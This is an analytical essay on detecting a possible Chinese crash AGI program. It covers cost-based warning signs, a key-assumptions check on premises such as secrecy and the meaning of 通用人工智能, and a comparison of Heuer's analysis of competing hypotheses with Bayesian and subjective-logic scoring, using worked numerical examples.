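Neither test could have told a crash program from an ordinary research center. Papers, posts, grants and conference talks show that people are working on something, but not who had to give up chips or staff for it, or whether the work would continue if it lost money. The team also didn't report how often the same searches would raise suspicions about universities with no AGI program, so nobody can estimate the false alarm rate. Calling Xiamen a success and Wuhan a failure measures how quickly the team noticed AI research, which is useful but doesn't show whether it could recognize a crash program.

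### The return to Wuhan

Three members of the team reviewed Wuhan's record again in May 2025. By then, the computing center had grown from 100 to 400 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion calculations per second). Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) reported in *Wuhan's AI Development* that the whole city expected to reach 30,000 petaflops that year, the highest concentration of any Chinese city.

This looks like one of the more useful signs on the 2022 list, but computing power concentrated in one city isn't necessarily devoted to one project. Wuhan's capacity belongs to several owners, and a center run by the telecom operator China Mobile has a claimed capacity of 1,500 petaflops, almost four times that of the AI computing center. The AI computing center is also small. If the figures refer to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match the center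 and about 30,000 could match the whole city. Some American companies were already building with many more than 30,000 in 2024.

The center's users fit C better than A. The center was serving 300 companies by September 2024, and a local industry association counted 995 AI companies in the city in 2023. But the institutes behind the work openly say they want AGI. One of them, which Peking University set up in 2022, is building a "social simulator" in which software agents represent the city's people. Officials could use it to monitor population movements or test policies, and its designers see it as a route to AGI because it would learn from something close to real life.

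Hannas and colleagues argue that spreading AI through factories and city services is part of China's path to AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to robots and other AI with a physical form, and concludes that China is on course both to enrich itself and to reach AGI. Its examples include a Beijing city plan for 10,000 such robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. MERICS, a German research institute on China, attributes the interest in robots mainly to a growing labor shortage and a wish to keep whole industries in China, with AGI as a possible extra benefit.

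If the CSET paper is right, widespread use of AI is poor evidence that China doesn't want AGI. It still isn't evidence of a crash program, because a plan that pays for itself through better factories requires no sacrifice. An analyst could learn more from cases where pursuing AGI conflicts with economic growth. Suppose the city kept an AI system in factories where it was slowing production, because the data was useful for training. That would be unexpected under C, since the system would be hurting the growth it was supposed to bring.

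### What strong signs have in common

The example suggests a general test. A company or an economic ministry normally does something only if it expects to get back more than it spends. Call the cost *C* and the expected return *R*, which includes future profits, growth, security and the favor of officials. A government with a crash program also counts *V*, the extra value that it places on getting AGI sooner. The actions that reveal a crash program are the ones that are worth their cost only because of *V*:

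*R* < *C* < *R* + *V*

Most of the signs on the CSET list fail this test because *C* is smaller than *R*. A new data center can earn money, a speech costs almost nothing, and foreign specialists are worth their salaries to any ambitious company. All three happen with or without a crash program, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. An action that costs more than it could return to a business or an ordinary ministry should be rare without a crash program.

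A financial loss doesn't pass the test on its own, because investors often accept years of losses in the hope of large profits. Officials and companies also make mistakes. Nobody planned China's surplus of electric carmakers, for example. Such waste usually comes from many separate decisions, so a single deliberate order that harms several companies at once is harder to explain as a mistake.

Someone also has to pay the cost, which a government staging a program for show would try to avoid.

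The most common mistake with these signs is to leave something out of *R*. An action can look irrational as business but make sense as a way to prevent leaks or stop cyberattacks. So each candidate for a strong sign needs to be compared with the best innocent explanation anyone can think of.

### Testing five candidates

The strongest candidate is an order for companies to hand over chips or staff to one AGI project. The companies lose revenue and perhaps their own models, and the economy loses their products. The best innocent explanation is rationing. An economic ministry might take scarce chips from a company that is wasting them and give them to hospitals or factories. The order could also be a response to an emergency. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese officials worry that models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could make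 cyberattacks much worse. Officials with that worry might want chips for a defensive system. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would check whether the companies were using the chips, who received them, and whether the order ended when the emergency did.

A profitable product left short of compute is a weaker sign, because every AI company has to divide its chips between serving customers and training new models. A company might let its service deteriorate for months because it expects the next model to earn far more. But a company short of chips can raise its prices and keep the customers who will pay most. If it instead spends a year turning away customers who would pay well above cost, it is giving up money for something else. The sign is much stronger if several rivals do this at once, since they would not all choose to lose customers.

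Chinese companies have won many users by releasing open models, so if they suddenly stopped, it might look like a state order. When a company stops for commercial reasons, it is usually because its best model has become good enough to sell. Security can also be a reason. AsiaOne describes draft export controls from October 2026 on 23 AI technologies, intended partly to prevent misuse such as writing malicious software with AI. The controls would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, simplify licenses for open-source exports, and leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through apps and websites.

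*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the same draft covers 12 solar and five biomedical technologies. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the revision a regular part of managing technology trade. The ministry would probably have said so in any case, but the solar entries do support that explanation, because an AGI program has no need to protect solar panels.

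A company that finishes a strong model and then neither publishes it nor sells access to it would be hard to explain as ordinary competition. Even then, the analyst should allow time for safety tests and check whether the company is using the model to build its next product. If a company that needs the revenue keeps a strong model off the market for a year, that would be a strong sign of a crash program.

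Travel bans are weak evidence of a crash AGI program, because a government gives up very little by keeping researchers in the country and preventing leaks is reason enough to do it. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes rules that took effect in September 2026 and allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", wording that could apply to any industry. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, connects the restrictions on AI specialists to fears of losing technology and talent. Those fears grew after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later ordered the companies to undo.

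China now requires the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get permission even for short trips. This too has precedents. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, by the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), notes that China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies, and in some cases by their families. A policy against leaks should mainly restrict the people who know the most. If a travel ban also covered a team's junior engineers and technicians, and the whole team then stopped appearing in public, preventing leaks would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

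The last candidate is a cut to another national priority. Governments cut programs for many reasons, such as a recession, a change of leadership, or a sector that has grown strong enough to do without subsidies. They may also move money to AI because they expect AI to do more for growth, which is ordinary industrial policy. The cut is a strong sign only if leaders still want what they are cutting and the money goes to one AGI project that won't help the economy soon. The reported diversion of American research funds to the Genesis Mission meets part of this description, but the mission's stated purpose is scientific discovery, not AGI.

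The test should work better in China than in the United States because American export controls have made the best AI chips scarce in China, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. A very large Chinese project would therefore probably have to take chips from other users, who might complain, miss deadlines or buy computing power abroad. In the United States, companies already build on such a large scale that the government could buy a great deal of computing power without leaving others short.

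Money is a less useful warning sign than chips because officials could pay for a crash program by moving money between sectors, but they could not create advanced chips that way. An analyst who can track only one kind of sacrifice should therefore track who loses access to chips.

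## Checking the assumptions behind the reading

Every likelihood ratio depends on assumptions about how a crash program would work. Missing researchers, for example, are strong evidence only if the program would hide its staff. In a key-assumptions check, analysts identify these assumptions and ask how their judgment would change if the assumptions were wrong. American intelligence agencies used such procedures much more after their failure in Iraq. The WMD Commission, as quoted by RAND, said analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

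The standard version comes from the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary, breaks it into four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
3. Ask why each premise must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises the judgment can't do without, and note what information would overturn each one.

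The summary illustrates this with the sniper who terrorized the Washington area in 2002. Investigators assumed the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. Checking their assumptions would have split this into five claims, some much weaker than others. A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the suburbs. The sniper was a Black man who had an accomplice and drove a blue Chevrolet.

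A textbook by Beebe and Pherson adds a step that IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* describes as sorting premises into supported, uncertain and unsupported. For a crash AGI program, an analyst can usefully call a premise solid if good evidence supports it in every plausible case, conditional if it holds only in circumstances the analyst can name, and unsupported if the analyst has mostly taken it for granted.

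Analysts can check their assumptions better after they have given each sign a likelihood ratio, because they can then change one premise, recalculate, and see whether the conclusion changes. At the start, they can't tell which premises matter. Scoring also introduces premises that nobody noticed earlier, since estimating how often a crash program would make researchers disappear requires assumptions about how the program would operate. Manuals nevertheless put the check near the start, and Georgetown University's *Checking Your Assumptions* places it right after analysts check their own biases.

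The table applies the check to seven premises. The sixth usually supports the view that China is not racing, and most of the others support the view that it is.

| Premise | Rating | Signs whose weight depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A crash program would be secret | Conditional | Missing researchers, halted publication, chips with no known user |
| It would need massed compute in a few places | Conditional | Giant data centers, concentrated compute, large power contracts |
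| Leaders believe AGI is near | Unsupported | Urgent speeches, deadlines, sudden increases in funding |
| The state can command private laboratories | Solid for restricting them, conditional for directing their research | Companies' hiring, new models and statements about AGI |
| Official texts mean AGI when they mention "general AI" | Conditional | Counts of the term, local plans, names of institutes and contests |
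| Spreading AI and pursuing AGI are alternatives | Unsupported | Adoption targets, robot programs, AI in factories |
| The rival reasons as we would | Unsupported | Any action that looks too costly to make business sense |

### Secrecy and massed compute

A government that fears sabotage or tighter chip controls has reason to hide a crash program. But Kuiken, speaking to Axios, cited both the secret Manhattan Project and the public Apollo program as models for an American AGI project. China also has reasons to be open. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, Kristy Loke examines Xi Jinping's call for an open AI strategy. A government that wants public enthusiasm, or wants foreigners to adopt its models, might prefer to run a large program in public.

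The evidence for massed compute is stronger. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that in 2023 the Beijing city government planned to combine computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing center, and to draw more from neighboring Tianjin and Hebei. City officials called the need "urgent". In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. If compute is that scarce, a Chinese crash program would have to pool what is available.

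Some prominent Chinese researchers reject this approach. For *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Yuan (2025) interviewed Song-Chun Zhu, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national political advisory body. Zhu called it a misconception that general AI is just big data, big compute and large models, and argued for "small data, big tasks". He has an interest in saying so, since his institute works on that alternative. The strongest models so far have also come from companies with enormous computing power. For an analyst, though, whether Zhu is right matters less than whether China's leaders believe him. If they do, a crash program might consist of several well-staffed institutes with modest data centers, and an analyst looking for giant data centers would miss it.

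The weakest part of the premise is that the compute would be "in a few places." Beijing's 2023 plan pooled compute across three neighboring jurisdictions, so one project could control a great deal of compute without a single huge site. The premise therefore matters more when interpreting satellite pictures of construction than when interpreting records of who has the right to use the chips.

### What leaders believe and whom they can command

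There is little evidence that China's leaders think AGI is near. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, said officials should attach importance to developing general AI. Two years later Xi led a Politburo study session on AI without mentioning general AI. The five-year plan published in 2026 includes an instruction to "explore development paths" for general AI, which is tentative wording for an urgent goal. The military has published more dramatic language, but with some caution. In January 2025 the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, in which Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University wrote that AGI must be a priority in future operations. In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang remarked that whenever people think they have covered 90 percent of the distance to advanced AI, they find they have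 barely passed 10 percent.

None of this shows what leaders say in private, and they may have changed their minds since. The check includes asking whether a premise has become less true over time. Here the analyst should also ask whether one has become more true, because AI has improved a great deal since Xi's 2025 session.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Alibaba has called AGI a certainty. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson takes the Alibaba remark and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model as signs that the state now sees AGI as attainable. That inference works only if companies speak for the state or act on its orders, which is a separate assumption.

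In 2022 Hannas and colleagues called state involvement in Chinese AI "ubiquitous", and the fines and travel limits described earlier show that the state can restrict companies. Directing their research is harder. Zhu complained that the "Battle of the Hundred Models" in 2023, when investors pushed many Chinese companies into the same market, produced imitations and wasted resources. A state that tightly controlled its laboratories and wanted AGI quickly would probably have prevented this. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* noted that after ChatGPT appeared, the government chose to widen access to compute and data rather than put key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions".

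That was a choice, so it doesn't rule out the state picking champions later. But an analyst who treats "could command" as "does command" will count every company's hiring spree as government action, and will switch from hypothesis D to A without any new evidence.

### What 通用人工智能 means

Much of the argument about Chinese intentions depends on the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Heide lists three translations: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence, and general-purpose artificial intelligence. The first translation suggests a machine that equals people across most tasks, while "general-purpose artificial intelligence" could describe a chatbot that people already use.

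Chinese definitions of the term don't settle whether it means human-level AI. The state-run Economic Daily, quoting the Politburo's 2023 statement, defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A system could have all four to some degree without matching a person. Hannas and colleagues read hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term covers a general search for more broadly capable AI, which might be below, equal to or above human level.

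Experts also translate 通用人工智能 differently. The University of Hong Kong's interpreting glossary translates AGI as 通用人工智慧, which differs only in the last character. The translators of Zhu's interview chose "general purpose AI" because, in their view, Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human thinking. But Zhu wanted a system that can do unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values. He proposed testing it with methods inspired by tests of human infants. "General purpose" is a fair translation in most texts, but it understates what Zhu meant.

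An analyst who counts uses of the term can therefore get too many hits. In December 2023, a contest in Inner Mongolia for applications of 通用人工智能 drew more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui province drew more than 300 teams. Johnson presents both contests as steps in an AGI strategy, but their titles advertised applications, which companies can build with existing models. The official Chinese edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) usually translates "general-purpose AI" as 通用型人工智能, which adds the character 型 to the usual Chinese term for AGI. It omits that character in at least two places, including the caption of a chart of test scores for existing models, so a search for the AGI term would flag those passages too.

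Counts can also be too low. Rong and Hu spelled out the Chinese term once in their article and then switched to the English letters "AGI", so a search for the Chinese characters would find only one hit in a full-page article on the subject. Alibaba's research academy described its goal in 2021 as 通用性的人工智能, which has two extra characters in the middle, and a few writers reverse the word order to 人工通用智能. An exact search would miss both versions, as well as the one in the Hong Kong glossary.

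Writing "AGI" in English letters doesn't remove the ambiguity either. The PLA Daily article's translator argues that Rong and Hu did this to show they meant transformative AI, and an editor's note does describe AGI as on a par with human intelligence. But Rong and Hu also called large language models "a representative form of AGI", which would include systems that existed when they wrote.

Readers of the same policies report opposite facts. Johnson traces an AGI goal back to the 2017 national plan, whereas a commentary in China-US Focus states that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". They disagree partly about what the words mean, and finding more documents that contain the same phrase wouldn't resolve that.

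A simple test is to replace "AGI" with "large models" and see whether the passage still makes sense. A contest for applications of large models makes sense, so the Inner Mongolia and Anhui contests are poor evidence about AGI. The five-year plan is harder to read that way, because by 2026 Chinese companies were selling large models to millions of people and officials had no need to "explore development paths" for them. The wording fits something that doesn't exist yet, but an instruction to explore is mild and falls far short of a crash program. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that the mention still matters because five-year plans usually affect how the Party judges provincial leaders. If so, provinces will start AGI projects whether or not Beijing is in a hurry, and those projects would be weak evidence of a crash program.

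The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) tells analysts using foreign texts to ask who translated them, how skilled the translator is, and whether the translator knows the subject's slang. For this term, which may or may not mean AGI, the analyst should also keep the original characters beside the translation and score the passage under both readings. If the likelihood ratio is well above 1 only under the AGI reading, the passage is weak evidence until other evidence establishes the meaning.

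### Spreading AI and thinking alike

Many people treat China's campaign to spread AI through the economy as evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* says China is trying to embed AI throughout its economy as quickly as possible rather than competing for AGI breakthroughs. The government's "AI+" plan set adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Spreading AI and pursuing AGI do conflict, because a chip that is answering factory managers' questions can't train a new model at the same time.

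But the same State Council plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), also calls for research on various approaches to AI. Johnson argues that the two goals support each other, because widespread use brings in money and political support for frontier research. Hannas and colleagues make a similar case for robots, as described earlier. A country can do both, as American companies do when they sell access to one model while training the next.

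If the goals are compatible, adoption targets have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they support neither the skeptics nor Johnson. They become informative only when chips are so scarce that officials have to choose between the goals.

The last premise is that the rival reasons as we would. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging. Artner, Girven and Bruce define it in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* as assuming that foreign leaders would behave much as we imagine our own would in similar circumstances. Many Americans think that whoever builds AGI first will have a decisive advantage, so they expect Beijing to think so too. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* points out that the American story of a race depends on the assumption that China is sprinting.

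Some Chinese writers do reason about AGI in ways familiar to Americans. Rong and Hu worried that AGI would reward striking first and start an arms race, and urged readers to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. They cited Western thinkers throughout, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Zhu drew nearly the opposite lesson from American talk of AGI, arguing that the United States benefits when other countries believe they need its chips and data, and that China should stop rushing to respond to foreign narratives. None of these three writers speaks for Xi, but they show that the American view isn't the only one in Beijing.

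Mirror-imaging is especially risky when applying the test of cost described earlier. Under that test, an action reveals a crash program if it is worth its cost only because of the value placed on getting AGI sooner, so the analyst has to estimate its other benefits as the rival sees them. The official summary of Xi's 2025 session, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), put self-reliance in its headline. If Chinese leaders value independence from foreign suppliers for its own sake, they may pay what looks like far too much for Chinese chips without being in any hurry to build AGI. An American analyst who left out that benefit could mistake the purchase for evidence of a crash program. Assuming that Chinese leaders never think as Americans do would be just as careless.

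### How one weaker assumption reorders the signs

The earlier example gave missing researchers a ratio of 25, because they would disappear 50 percent of the time with a crash program and 2 percent of the time without one. The 50 percent assumed a secret program. Suppose the analyst is only half sure that a program would be secret, and thinks an open one would remove researchers from view 5 percent of the time. The chance of the sign with a crash program is then:

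(0.5 × 0.50) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 27.5 percent

Dividing by 2 percent gives a ratio of about 14. The disappearance now raises the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to 42 percent, instead of to 57 percent.

Other signs gain weight when the analyst is less sure that a program would be secret. Suppose an open program would publish an order moving chips to a named AGI project 75 percent of the time, and that such an order would appear 2 percent of the time with either a secret program or no program. An analyst who is certain of secrecy would give the order a ratio of 1 and ignore it. An analyst who puts the chance of secrecy at 50 percent would give it a ratio of about 19, which makes it stronger evidence than the missing researchers instead of weaker.

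Doubt about whether a crash program would be secret makes researchers' disappearances weaker evidence of one, and it also weakens the evidence against one when nobody disappears. If no researchers have disappeared, an analyst who is certain of secrecy should lower the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. An analyst who is only half sure of secrecy should lower it to 3.7 percent, because an open program would usually leave its researchers in view.

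### Premises that no evidence could overturn

The final step of the check is to ask what information would overturn a premise. For some premises, nothing would. One example is Kuiken's advice in 2025, in answer to a question about DeepSeek, that Americans should always assume China could surprise them. The advice is defensible as a rule for planning, just as it is sensible to buy fire insurance without evidence of a fire. It becomes a mistake when an analyst uses it to interpret evidence, because the analyst will then treat silence as proof of concealment.

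Silence can barely raise the probability of a secret program. Suppose a country with no crash program would show no suspicious signs 98 percent of the time. Even if a secret program hid itself perfectly, the likelihood ratio for silence would be 1 / 0.98, or 1.02, which raises a probability of 5 percent to 5.1 percent. If the program would show signs more than 2 percent of the time, silence is evidence against it. An analyst can still believe in a well-hidden program, but the reason has to be in the prior, where others can see and dispute it.

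DeepSeek is a poor example of concealment, since the company published the model that surprised American forecasters. Their surprise is a good reason to widen the range of their forecasts, which had been wrong, but it was not evidence that the Chinese government was hiding something better. A former practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that intelligence failures have often come from hidden assumptions about "missing" information rather than from a failure to connect the information available.

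Johnson's reading of official speeches has a similar problem. Johnson counts mentions of general AI as evidence of an AGI strategy, but also writes that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". If a speech supports the conclusion whether or not it uses the term, we can't use the speeches to test that conclusion.

Skeptics can also make their conclusion impossible to disprove, by dismissing every official mention of AGI as a mistranslation, every ambitious laboratory as a private venture and every military article as speculation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little sign of a top-down Chinese AGI effort, was more careful and acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector.

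As with the earlier hypotheses, the analyst can make an untestable premise testable by attaching an observation and a date to it. Both believers in a hidden program and skeptics should say in advance what would count against their view. If either side refuses, its premise should not affect the ratios.

### Whether the check improves judgment

There is little direct evidence that a key-assumptions check improves intelligence analysis. Artner and colleagues at RAND found that no intelligence agency they examined routinely measured how such techniques affected the quality of its analysis, and that there was little or no evidence on whether particular techniques reduced the errors they were designed to prevent. None of the experiments they listed tested the key-assumptions check on its own. The nearest evidence concerns devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view. Academic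 studies found that it doesn't necessarily make people reexamine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred.

In RAND's pilot study, intelligence papers that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes than papers that didn't. The sample was small, and considering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make analysts right more often. Careful analysts may also be more likely to use the techniques, so their papers might have been better anyway. The assumptions check is particularly hard to study because a finished paper often contains no trace of it. Many analysts told the RAND team that the techniques took too long, though supporters replied that using them early saves time in editing.

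*Key Assumptions Check* describes how Scott Roberts, a security analyst, tried to automate the check by having OpenAI's GPT-4 look for assumptions in a report on North Korean technology workers. The model found about 30, of varying quality. Because it read the report in pieces, it often labeled a claim as an assumption when the evidence for it was in another part. People can make the same error when they list premises without going back to the sources.

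The National Research Council recommended testing such techniques under conditions as close as possible to those analysts face. Until someone does, analysts can run their own small test by recording each ratio before and after the check. If the ratios never change, the analysts are probably treating the check as a formality.

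## Weighing the hypotheses against each other

After checking the assumptions, the analyst has to weigh all the evidence against all six hypotheses at once. Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain teach a procedure for this called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed at the CIA in the 1970s.

Heuer writes in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right and stop once they have found enough support for it. This often goes wrong because most of that evidence fits other answers too. Few people can compare several hypotheses in their heads, so the ACH procedure uses a table.

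### The eight steps

| Step | What the analyst does | Result | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hypotheses | Brainstorms explanations with people who think differently | Usually no more than seven hypotheses | Dropping one for lack of evidence when nothing contradicts it |
| 2. Evidence | Lists facts, assumptions, and expected events that haven't happened | Evidence for and against each hypothesis | Listing only what someone has reported |
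| 3. Table | Takes one item at a time and marks how well it fits each hypothesis | A table showing which items separate the hypotheses | Working through one hypothesis at a time |
| 4. Refinement | Rewords, merges or adds hypotheses, and removes items that fit them all | A shorter table and a list of removed items | Leaving out whatever is really driving the judgment |
| 5. Ranking | Looks for evidence against each hypothesis | A rough order of likelihood | Counting support, or treating the count as the answer |
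| 6. Sensitivity | Asks what would change if the key items were wrong or planted | A list of things to recheck | Skipping the step because the ranking looks clear |
| 7. Report | States how likely every hypothesis is | A judgment with the reasons for rejecting the alternatives | Reporting only the winner |
| 8. Milestones | Names future events that would change the ranking | A watch list | Listing only events that would confirm the favorite |

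With a secret crash program, it is easy to make the first-step mistake of treating an unproven hypothesis as a disproved one. Heuer argues that American intelligence agencies did this before India's 1998 nuclear tests, when they reported no indication that India would test soon. The analysts should also have considered that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and asked whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if so. Heuer would keep such a hypothesis until something disproves it, or at least until a systematic search has found no evidence for it.

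### Whether Iraq would retaliate

Heuer's example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed the headquarters of its intelligence service in 1993. He made up the evidence and the marks. A plus means the item of evidence fits the hypothesis, a minus means it counts against the hypothesis, and a double minus means it counts strongly against the hypothesis.

| Evidence | No retaliation | Minor terrorist attacks | Major terrorist attack |
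|---|---|---|---|
| E1. Saddam Hussein says Iraq will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| E2. Iraq launched no terrorist campaign during the 1991 Gulf War | + | + | − |
| E3. Assumption: Iraq does not want to provoke another war | + | + | − |
| E4. Radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents become longer or more frequent | − | + | + |
| E5. Iraq tells its embassies to tighten security | − | + | + |
| E6. Assumption: Saddam would lose too much face by not retaliating | −− | + | + |
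| Total minuses | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The analyst first reads across the rows to see how well each item separates the hypotheses. E1 is useless, because Saddam might make this statement whatever he was planning. E4 is more helpful, because Iraq would be more likely to send its agents extra messages if it were preparing an attack. E6 has the most influence, but it is an assumption about Saddam's pride rather than an observation.

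The analyst then reads down the columns. The hypothesis of minor attacks has no minuses, so it ranks as most likely, and the hypothesis of no retaliation ranks last. Heuer calls this only a rough ranking. He tells analysts who disagree with it to work out what they left out of the table and add it.

The example also has two weaknesses. Iraq might have contacted its agents and guarded its embassies because it expected another American strike, so E4 and E5 could have the same ordinary cause. The minor-attacks hypothesis is a middle option, so it is harder to contradict than either extreme.

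### Why contradictions count more than support

Heuer ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them because an analyst can find a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis. The length of that list may therefore depend more on how hard the analyst looked than on whether the hypothesis is true. But a single fact that doesn't fit can be enough to reject a hypothesis. If a suspect was in another city at the time of a burglary, it doesn't matter how many other clues suggest that he did it.

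But intelligence analysts rarely have evidence as decisive as an alibi. If China's leading laboratories publish their best models, a secret crash program becomes less likely, but the state could still be running one elsewhere. The analyst needs to know how much less likely, and a minus sign doesn't show that. Counting only minuses also ignores evidence that supports one hypothesis more than another. An analyst could reasonably give two hypotheses a plus for the same event, even though it might have a 95 percent chance under one and a 40 percent chance under the other.

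Counting also lets a vague hypothesis win by default. In this invented table, two hypotheses make definite predictions and the third makes almost none.

| Evidence | Secret crash program | Industrial policy to spread AI | "China is serious about AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories publish their best models | − | + | + |
| The state gives scarce chips to large training runs before hospitals | + | − | + |
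| The state lets an AGI company go bankrupt | − | + | + |
| Total minuses | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hypothesis "China is serious about AGI" ranks first because no evidence could count against it. It would still have had no minuses if the laboratories had kept their models secret or the state had rescued the company.

Probabilities correct this, because the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100 percent. A hypothesis that fits either outcome equally well can give each only 50 percent. Its chance of producing all three events is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If industrial policy gives the events chances of 90, 20 and 90 percent, its chance of producing all three is 16.2 percent. If a secret program gives them 10, 80 and 10 percent, its chance is 0.8 percent. Industrial policy now ranks first, even though one of the events counts against it.

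A second failure occurs when several copies of one fact outvote a decisive one.

| Evidence | Crash program | No crash program |
|---|---|---|
| The state takes chips from paying customers for one AGI project | + | −− |
| A newspaper reports that leading laboratories still publish their models | − | + |
| A think tank repeats the newspaper's report | − | + |
| An official cites the think tank | − | + |
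| Total minuses | 3 | 2 |

The hypothesis with fewer minuses wins. The crash program has three and the rival hypothesis has two, so the crash program loses. But the last three rows all rest on one report, and if the analyst merges them, the crash program has only one minus and wins.

Analysts who use probabilities still have to find duplicate reports first, as they would with any other scoring method. Suppose the chip order is 25 times as likely with a crash program as without one, and continued publication has a 50 percent chance with a program and a 90 percent chance without one. From a starting probability of 5 percent, the two facts together raise the probability of a crash program to about 42 percent. If the analyst counts the publication report three times, the result is about 18 percent.

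### Counting compared with Bayesian scoring

The National Research Council objected that ACH ignores how plausible each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. It also warned that adding many unlikely hypotheses could make a favored one look stronger than it is.

Heuer's Iraq table can show how much the starting probabilities matter. Suppose each plus means a 60 percent chance of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true, each minus a 30 percent chance, and the double minus a 10 percent chance. Multiplying down each column and applying Bayes' rule gives the results below. The starting probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent reflect the view that Iraq would usually not retaliate.

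| Scoring method | No retaliation | Minor attacks | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuer's count of minuses | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Probabilities, starting equal | 3% | 77% | 19% |
| Probabilities, starting at 80, 15 and 5% | 17% | 77% | 6% |
| Same starting point, without E6 | 55% | 41% | 3% |

Without the assumption about Saddam's pride, no retaliation becomes the most likely outcome. An analyst who only counted minuses would not notice this, because the hypothesis of minor attacks would still have none. In his sixth step, Heuer asks analysts to question assumptions like this one, but counting minuses can hide how much the conclusion depends on them.

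Heuer does allow analysts to replace the pluses and minuses with probabilities.

### Pope and Jøsang's formal version

Pope and Jøsang kept most of Heuer's steps but had software calculate the ranking. Their version also separates a well-supported probability from a guess. The analyst expresses each judgment as an amount of belief, *b*, disbelief, *d*, and uncertainty, *u*, which add up to 1. The expected probability is:

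*b* + (*a* × *u*)

Here *a* is the base rate, the probability the analyst would use with no other information. With a base rate of 0.5, a belief of 0.8 and no uncertainty gives a probability of 80 percent. So does a belief of 0.6 with uncertainty of 0.4, but the analyst can see that this figure rests on much less evidence.

The software calculates a sign's diagnosticity by comparing what the analyst would believe if the sign appeared with what the analyst would believe if it didn't:

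diagnosticity = ½ × the sum, over all hypotheses, of |P(hypothesis if the sign appears) − P(hypothesis if it does not)|

The score runs from 0, for a useless sign, to 1, for a sign that can settle whether a hypothesis is true. Pope and Jøsang also calculate the score for smaller groups of hypotheses. In one of their examples, a sign scores 1.0 for separating the first hypothesis from the other two but 0.3 for separating those two from each other. An analyst could use these narrower scores to find signs that distinguish a secret crash program from an open one.

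The diagnosticity score combines the value of seeing a sign with the value of not seeing it. The earlier budget surge had a 95 percent chance of occurring with a crash program and an 80 percent chance without one. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, its score is 0.34, which seems fairly high for such a weak sign. Almost all of that comes from the case where no surge occurs, which would be fairly strong evidence against a crash program. The score therefore helps an analyst decide what to look for, but once the analyst knows that a surge has happened, the likelihood ratio of 1.19 is the better guide.

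Pope and Jøsang advise giving every hypothesis the same base rate when the event can happen only once. The six hypotheses used here would then start at about 17 percent each, which gives the two kinds of crash program 33 percent together, compared with 5 percent in an earlier example. Merging the two hypotheses about industrial policy and commercial competition would raise the crash programs' starting share to 40 percent without any change in the world.

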